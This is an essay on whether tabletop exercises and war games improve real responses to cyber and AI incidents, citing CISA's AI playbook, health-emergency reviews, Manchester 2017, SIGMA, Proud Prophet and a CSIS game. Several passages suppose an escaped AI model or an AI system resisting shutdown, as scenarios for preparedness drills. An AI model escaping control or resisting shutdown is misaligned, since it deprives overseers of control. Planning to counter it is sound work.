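CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI incidents with industry partners in 2024. Microsoft hosted the first, in Virginia in June. Participants worked through a security incident involving an AI system and discussed how their organisations would share information about it. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second in San Francisco, with a scenario set in the financial sector. About 150 specialists from government, industry and international organisations contributed.

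In January 2025, CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which it had first announced as the AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook. It explains what companies should tell CISA about an AI-related attack or weakness, and what CISA will do with the information. Sharing is voluntary. The first exercise helped lay the groundwork for the playbook, and the second helped refine it. But CISA has publicly described more of what participants discussed than of what they got wrong, so it is hard to tell which instructions came from the exercises and which any experienced incident responder would have written anyway.

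It is also unclear whether anyone has used the playbook in a real AI incident. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an obvious occasion to use it, but the victim and the company whose agents were responsible took days to connect the attack to those agents. A playbook for sharing information helps only if people who notice something odd know that it is worth reporting and whom to tell. CISA could test this without a scenario about AI behaviour. One company would report a fictional intrusion at night, and CISA would measure how long the right developer took to ring back.

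### What researchers have measured

A live test measures systems and procedures, but researchers have little evidence so far on whether people learn anything from cyber tabletop exercises.

*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) studied 76 learners in 23 teams in the Czech Republic and Estonia. The teams played an organisation's incident responders in sessions of about 90 minutes. They used INJECT, a free web platform that delivers injects automatically and logs everything players do. Each team could complete up to 18 milestones, such as blocking a suspicious address.

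The researchers rated the kind of thinking each milestone required on a standard six-level scale, from remembering facts to creating something new. They rated the team's emails on the same scale and gave each milestone a mismatch score of 0, 1 or 2. Each extra point of mismatch reduced the odds of completing the milestone by about 35%, with a plausible range of 10% to 52%. For example, one extra point would lower a 60% chance of completion to about 49%.

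That effect is real but small, and the thinking measures together explained only about 4% of the variation in success. The score is also flawed because the researchers gave the highest mismatch to the fifth of cases that had no emails to rate, even though most of these were simple tasks that didn't call for an email.

Computer models that used the text of the emails and the activity logs did better than a model that used only the ratings of thinking. Given one completed and one failed milestone, the best model picked out the completed one about 80% of the time, compared with 54% for the ratings model and 50% for guessing. A facilitator could use such a model to notice a team in trouble. But Borchers and colleagues measured success inside the exercise and did not test the learners before and after it, so the study can't show that anyone learned to handle a real incident.

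*Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) draws 24 practical lessons from 25 exercises run on the same platform between October 2024 and March 2026. The reported total is 743 trainees, but the number of different people was probably closer to 400, because one course accounts for 444 of the total and appears to have put the same students through four exercises each. The lessons come from questionnaires and from discussions among eight instructors, who saw more engagement and teamwork but had no comparison group.

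Some of the lessons are still useful. Designers who didn't find out what trainees needed tended to write about their own interests. They also found it hard to stop thinking of a scenario as a story and to plan for players never taking the expected action. Designers have to solve the same problem when they write an events list.

The platform could help with a better experiment, since it can give up to 100 teams the same scenario at once. An agency could randomly assign half of its duty teams to a tabletop exercise and, a month later, give every team the same unannounced test, such as getting an account closed at night. If the teams that had done the exercise were faster, that would be good evidence that they had learned something from it.

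### Live tests for AI incidents

A developer could test its shutdown procedure at night, much as the cyber agency planned to test its account closures. The developer would put copies of a harmless program on rented servers, ask the duty engineer to stop them all, and record when she stopped the last one she found and how many she missed.

Outside specialists should take part in exercises too. Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach* describes a real intrusion at an agency that had never tested its response plan. The lack of clear procedures delayed help from outside specialists. An agency that expects an AI company's engineers to examine a compromised system should have them log in during an exercise as well as listing them in the plan.

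The preparations for Eligible Receiver are worth copying as well. The red team had the written consent of the systems' owner, a limit on its tools and a lawyer who approved each step. An AI test that involves cloud companies or hospitals needs their consent. Somebody also has to know exactly which events belong to the test, because staff who expect a drill may ignore a real attack that happens at the same time.

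The red team is much harder to copy. The NSA's hackers guessed passwords, searched rubbish bins and lied on the phone, as human intruders were known to do, so their success was evidence about real attacks. A team playing an AI system that resists shutdown has no such record to follow, and letting a real model attack live systems could cause the incident the exercise is meant to prevent. A developer that stops all its harmless copies in an hour learns how fast its staff are, but not whether an hour would be fast enough in a real incident.

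The cyber agency can test the hospital scenario without a red team. It could start by calling all 300 hospitals on a Friday evening and counting how many answer within an hour. It could then ask two of them to order one drug by phone for a morning, with the AI agent still running as a backup.

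## Whether exercises change real decisions

If two hospitals spend a morning ordering a drug by phone, the cyber agency will learn whether they can do it, but it may then do nothing with the answer. Sponsors usually justify an exercise by its effect on some future emergency, and a lot has to happen after the exercise for it to have that effect.

### Four links from a session to a better response

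For an exercise to improve the response to a real emergency, players have to change their minds about something, somebody has to recommend a change, an institution has to make it, and the change has to help when the emergency comes. Each step needs different evidence.

| Link | Good evidence | What organisers often offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Players change their minds | The same questions before, after and some months later, with a comparison group | A feedback form at the end of the day |
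| Somebody recommends a change | A dated report, and a record of what staff already knew | The report alone |
| An institution changes something | A law, budget or procedure that cites the exercise or repairs a fault found in it | A statement that work is under way |
| The change helps in a real event | Records showing that responders used it, and what happened where they lacked it | Responders' belief that it helped |

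The links can come in a different order, and some can be missing. Technicians could fix the weak passwords found in Eligible Receiver 97 without anybody changing their mind, and a player may act years later on what they remember from an exercise, even if there was no report. Evidence for one link doesn't establish the next, and most of the published evidence concerns the first two.

### What players believe afterwards

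Waddington, Thomas and colleagues measured attitudes before and after *Defcon*, a computer game of nuclear war. They randomly assigned 141 college students to play it or read an article, and the two groups' answers about nuclear weapons then differed on three pairs of questions. Women and people who seldom played games changed their attitudes more. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a feedback form, but the students don't make decisions about nuclear weapons, so the study doesn't show whether the game would change those decisions.

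*The As-If Machine* (2026) tested, in two experiments, an AI tool that helps people imagine themselves living with the consequences of a policy. Users felt closer to the risk than people who had read an expert's account of it, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. This means an average user felt closer to the risk than about 64% of the readers did. The tool changed users' attitudes to the policy less reliably.

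The researchers suspect that closeness matters most when people have not yet made up their minds. Of their two topics, science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites, and ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in people's views on funding. If they are right, an exercise on an escaped AI model may persuade officials more easily now than it will once the parties have taken sides. But people used the tool alone and made no government decisions, so the result may not apply to a crisis simulation.

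AI exercises have mostly relied on players' comments as evidence of their effects. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a three-hour game about advanced AI that 19 leaders of the animal movement played in Warsaw in September 2025. One player said they had come to believe that the movement's chance to influence the future was closing fast. Another said that old strategies were not built for the world they were entering. The organisers collected these comments after the game, so they don't show how many players already held the same opinions when they arrived.

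The Hoover Institution writes that senior decision-makers often rely on lessons from games they once played, and that a realistic game can persuade them far more than a laboratory model. If so, a badly designed exercise could mislead a future minister for years. Inkstick's *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, however, warns that enthusiasm after a good game fades quickly, and urges organisers to get findings to sponsors at once. Both could be true, since players may remember what happened in a game long after they lose the motivation to act on it.

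The cyber agency could measure this with little extra work. It could ask every invited official how many hours it would take to close an escaped model's accounts, and who would give the order. A random half would attend the first session, and the rest would attend a session six months later. If the agency repeated the questions just before the second session, it would see whether the first group's answers had changed and stayed changed.

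### What reviews of emergency exercises measured

Health services have studied their exercises more than most organisations. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 86 studies, about three-quarters of them from the United States. Straight after an exercise, participants knew more about emergency plans and felt more competent and confident. Organisations most often reported finding gaps in their plans or having a chance to share lessons. Only a few studies tracked the effects in everyday work or a real emergency.

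Later reviewers have sorted outcomes using a scale devised by the training specialist Donald Kirkpatrick. Its levels are "reaction" (what participants thought of the training), "learning" (what they knew or could do at the end), "behaviour" (whether they later did their jobs differently) and "results" (whether the organisation or its patients did better). *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) applies the scale to exercises that send out real crews and equipment. *Tabletop Simulations in Medical Emergencies* (2025) covers discussions and similar formats. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) covers tabletop exercises on the work that ambulance crews and others do before patients reach hospital.

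| Review | Studies | Reaction | Learning | Behaviour | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pek and colleagues | 20 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| *Tabletop Simulations in Medical Emergencies* | 70 | 37 | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| Prashanth and colleagues | 13 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 3 |

In every row, the two columns closest to a real emergency are nearly empty. Each of the 70 studies in the middle row is counted once, but a study in the other rows can be counted in several columns.

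Much of the remaining evidence is self-reported. Of the 13 studies that Prashanth and colleagues reviewed, seven asked participants about satisfaction, five asked about confidence, and five had them rate their own knowledge, competence or preparedness. Eight also set a knowledge test. *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events* (Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach, 2022) reviews 22 studies, whose findings were mostly self-reported.

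*Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* gives a typical result. At the end of an exercise, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They may have been right, but they had no emergency to check their judgment against. Participants can be less impressed than organisers. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, players gave their lowest ratings to the exercises' ability to find key gaps, the benefit organisations most often claimed in the 2017 review.

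Studies that test a skill are more convincing than those that rely on participants' own ratings. *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents* (Baxter, Ahmed and Lee, 2026) reviewed 17 studies, including some of each kind. In one that tested a skill, staff putting on protective equipment still scored 49% above their starting level three months after training. At another hospital, staff who did drills of about seven minutes every week for half a year carried out more of the critical actions by the end, though no faster. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high to very high, partly because participants dropped out; in one study, only 14 of 42 took the final quiz.

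An AI exercise can measure skills of this kind, such as reaching a developer's duty engineer, because it is known what counts as success. The evidence is much less useful for judgments with no agreed answer, such as when to declare an emergency.

The reviews also suggest that many organisers skip debriefing, the most useful part of an exercise. *Identifying what components of full-scale emergency exercises improve disaster response learning* (Waring, Moisi and colleagues, 2024) examined 31 studies and credited debriefing, along with realism and enough time to correct mistakes. Pek and colleagues found a debriefing in only five of their 20 studies, although some authors may not have mentioned theirs. Reporting is generally poor. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) judged that only six of 15 studies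 gave enough information to meet more than half of its quality criteria.

### Manchester, two months after a rehearsal

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena. Local health staff had rehearsed a similar attack twice that March. In Exercise Elsa, a tabletop, 108 of them discussed two simultaneous incidents with about 400 casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, ambulance services and hospitals responded in real time to a simulated bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport. Participants in both exercises used a new plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take.

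Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 people who had responded to the 2017 attacks in Britain, 79 of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. All four links appear in the interviews. Staff had worried about the patient numbers in the plan, and Exercise Socrates convinced them that their hospitals could cope. Managers were still refining the plan when the bomb went off, but the exercise had given them enough confidence to use it, so ambulance controllers didn't have to call hospitals to ask which had room. One hospital had also fixed a problem with its blood supply that the exercise had exposed.

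The survey supports this less well. Staff who had taken part in an exercise rated their own training at 3.61 on average, compared with 3.06 for the others. The groups clearly differed on none of the other 17 ratings. Their average ratings of their own performance on the night were 4.06 and 3.94 respectively, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The survey and interviews record what staff thought of their own response, so Skryabina and colleagues go too far in calling their findings "strong objective evidence". Some of the researchers also worked for Public Health England, which had helped with the exercises. But comparing staff who had attended an exercise with staff who hadn't would probably have missed the main benefit anyway. Under the plan, each ambulance went to a suitable hospital whether or not its crew had attended an exercise, and several interviewees said that colleagues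 who had missed the exercises relied on those who had attended.

The timing was also unusually lucky. Staff stressed how fresh the exercise was in their minds, and one doubted that the response would have gone as smoothly six months later. The rehearsed attack also closely resembled the real one. The only study of a real response in the review by Pek and colleagues describes a similar case, a school shooting in Colorado six months after an exercise. An agency preparing for an unprecedented AI incident can't count on such a close match, so it would do better to copy the blood supply repair than to hope for a scenario as accurate as the one in Socrates.

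### SIGMA and Proud Prophet

People often cite the Pentagon's 1964 SIGMA war games as a warning that officials ignored, and its 1983 game, Proud Prophet, as one that changed nuclear policy.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff held SIGMA I-64 in April 1964 and SIGMA II-64 in September. Both tested the idea that gradually increasing military pressure would make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. In the games, the North held out, and the American side had to choose between a larger war and a retreat. The September players included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser. Sustained bombing of the North began in March 1965, and the first American ground combat units landed that month. H. R. McMaster's history *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), which draws on the declassified game reports, argues that officials disregarded the results.

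The dates support the claim that policy went ahead regardless, but they don't show that the games had no effect on the players. A State Department study led by Robert Johnson had already warned in early 1964 that bombing was unlikely to break the North's will. Officials with political reasons to reject that study had the same reasons to reject a game. A player who favoured heavy bombing from the start could also have blamed a bad outcome on the gradual approach instead of the war itself. SIGMA therefore seems to have failed at the third link, and it is hard to say whether a better game would have had more effect.

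The case that Proud Prophet changed real decisions depends heavily on Paul Bracken's *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). In Bracken's account, Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, and John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, secretly took part and followed actual American strategy. In the game, limited nuclear strikes grew into an exchange that killed half a billion people. Bracken writes that the shock led the administration to drop several ideas about fighting a limited nuclear war and to tone down its language.

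The released documents can't settle this, because the government has deleted much of the after-action report. The timing doesn't settle it either, since other things could help explain a softer tone in 1984. President Reagan had already said in a radio address in April 1982, fourteen months before the game, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In the autumn of 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. A NATO exercise that November, Able Archer, alarmed some Soviet officials.

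A revised war plan that cited Proud Prophet, or a note from Weinberger explaining what he changed and why, would be much better evidence. It is reasonable to believe the game shook its players, but its effect on policy remains unproven.

### Traces of influence from AI exercises

The clearest example so far of exercises affecting a real decision is from 2024, when two exercises helped CISA write its playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. Public accounts of the exercises held in 2025 and 2026 describe many recommendations but hardly any changes.

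On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, hosted the exercise with the most powerful players, who were members of two committees of the US House of Representatives. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, Republicans and Democrats played US officials in the summer of 2027. In the scenario, China had nearly blockaded Taiwan, and its hackers were attacking the American transport networks that would carry troops and supplies.

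CSIS's *Red Kraken* is named after the AI agent that played China. Its designers had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, freight railways and cargo-scheduling software, and won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than the other side. The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days. When the Americans spread their defences widely, it switched to logistics software they had left unprotected.

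The rules made some of this likely. Suppose each side had 30 tokens and the Americans placed three on every target. An attacker who saw that could put six tokens on each of five targets and win all five. The players may well have learned that they can't defend everything at once, but the result doesn't show that logistics software is weaker than ports.

There is little evidence for each link between an exercise and a decision. Michael McCaul, the Republican who led the members' participation, said after the game that Taiwan was ill-prepared and that Congress should explore including cyber weapons in foreign military sales, according to a news report reproduced in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). Nobody published his views from before the game, but he had told the players at the start that cyber operations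 would lead in any war.

CSIS recommended that Congress renew a law on sharing information about cyber threats, extend grants to states and cities, and fund more games with AI agents. CSIS runs such games, so it has an interest in that last recommendation. It also pointed to a bill to increase federal cybersecurity funding, but a member of Congress had introduced that bill in June, before the game.

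Neither the House Committee on Homeland Security nor CSIS names a bill, budget or plan that resulted from the exercise. Both wrote their accounts soon after it, and Congress rarely acts within weeks, so the omission is weak evidence that the exercise had no effect. But nobody can yet cite the exercise as proof that such games change laws.

The US Army may have come closer to a change. After a cyber defence exercise with technology executives, it began considering a "risk continuum" policy that would let AI agents act with less human supervision in wartime than in peacetime, according to Breaking Defense. The exercise used a deliberately dire scenario set in 2027. If the Army adopts the policy and cites the exercise, that would be a good example of the third link. It would not show that the policy was wise. Players facing a dire attack are likely to want faster defences, and they may not have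 played a case in which an agent shut down the wrong network.

Other organisers have reported needs that came up in their exercises. Shamir and colleagues report that officials in their European sessions wanted governments to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, because players had spent their time debating what they were facing. The officials also wanted technical staff who could judge a model's risks without relying on its developer. A government could show that it had acted by publishing a threshold or hiring the staff. Girven lists needs that came up repeatedly in RAND's first 52 runs, but no decision that anybody made because of them.

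Companies have disclosed even less. The planning that Axios reported in October 2026 was meant to influence future laws, and OpenAI's statement about its exercises did not mention any changes to its procedures.

So far, AI exercises have most visibly influenced other exercises. Sentient Futures adapted its game from the one based on *AI 2027*, and published its own materials so that others could do the same. RAND's method has spread to Europe. This shows that organisers find the formats useful, but not that governments are better prepared.

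### Why causes are hard to establish

Organisations that choose to hold exercises differ from those that don't. Suppose 40 of 100 agencies are well run, and 70% of those have a working night contact list, compared with 30% of the other 60. If only the well-run agencies hold exercises, the agencies that hold them will be more than twice as likely to have a working list, even if the exercises achieved nothing. Choosing at random which organisations exercise first, as in the experiment suggested earlier for duty teams, would avoid this bias.

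For the fourth link, there are usually too few real emergencies to compare. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, but large emergencies were so rare that researchers could learn little from statistics about what worked. AI agencies have even fewer cases to study.

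Findings also tend to repeat what staff already knew. After an earlier game about Taiwan, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party listed clearing a $19 billion backlog of arms sales among its lessons. Officials could have found that figure in government records. The game may have made members care about the backlog, which would be a real effect, but it didn't reveal a new problem. Organisers can distinguish new findings from known problems by asking staff for a sealed list of known faults before the game. If the after-action report adds nothing to that list, the sponsor should ask why nobody had acted on it.

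Secrecy removes much of the remaining evidence. Reporters had to leave the July 2026 exercise before play began so that lawmakers could speak freely. That is a good reason to exclude them, but it prevents outsiders from comparing what players decided with what they said later. Organisations that might publish a good result have a further reason to keep quiet if they fail badly. Ledbury and colleagues knew of annual mass-casualty exercises that never appeared in a journal. Secrecy can also hide successes, since an agency that fixes a dangerous weakness may not want to reveal that it existed.

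### Turning a finding into a tested change

*The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* argues that exercises are effective only if somebody carries out their recommendations. That is slightly too strong, because players can learn their roles even if nobody does, but an organisation has more control over carrying out recommendations than over any other step. The usual method is to give every corrective action an owner and a deadline, publish its progress, and test the result.

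Suppose the cyber agency has run its night-time test of the account-closure procedure. The duty officer obtained the court order by 4:10 a.m., and two of the three cloud companies closed their dummy accounts half an hour later. The third account was still open when the exercise ended at 8 a.m. A recommendation for "better communication with cloud providers" would be weak, because nobody could prove the agency had failed to follow it. The agency could write this instead.

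| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | From 4:10 a.m. until the exercise ended, nobody answered the third company's emergency number. |
| Cause | The number rings in an office that is empty at night. |
| Corrective action | Obtain a number that an engineer with the power to close accounts will answer at any hour, and write it into the company's contract. |
| Owner | The agency's head of operations, by name |
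| Deadline | 30 September |
| Proof | An engineer answers within ten minutes on three unannounced night calls. |
| Public entry | "One cloud company could not be reached at night. Repair due by 30 September." The agency withholds the company's name and the number. |
| Retest | A second night run of the whole procedure, with different staff |
| If the deadline passes | The director decides in October on the assumption that the company can't be reached at night. |

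The owner works for the agency because the agency can't set deadlines for another organization's employees. If the company refuses, the head of operations can still change the contract or find another supplier, while an owner without that power could only report that the problem remained.

The retest also has to reproduce the conditions in which the fault appeared. The agency had planned its second run for a weekday afternoon in September, when people are at their desks, so the company would have passed even if it had repaired nothing.

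The public list should separate actions that are open, finished but untested, and successfully retested. It also needs a category for actions the agency has dropped, with the reason, since some repairs are not worth making. Without these distinctions, an official can describe almost anything as progress, as happened after Exercise Cygnus.

Few figures show how many corrective actions organisations complete. More than three and a half years after the Cygnus exercise, Britain had, by its own count, fully addressed eight of the lessons, or 36%. In the review by Ledbury and colleagues, 13 of 22 papers, or 59%, reported actions that hospitals had taken or intended to take, but this doesn't show what share of the actions were completed. Neither figure shows whether assigning owners and deadlines raises the completion rate, though an action without an owner seems unlikely to get done.

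The share of corrective actions completed after an exercise can also mislead. An agency with ten actions could update nine phone lists, go another year without a legal power it needs, and report that it was 90% finished. It should publish its oldest unfinished action next to the percentage, with the name of the person responsible for it.
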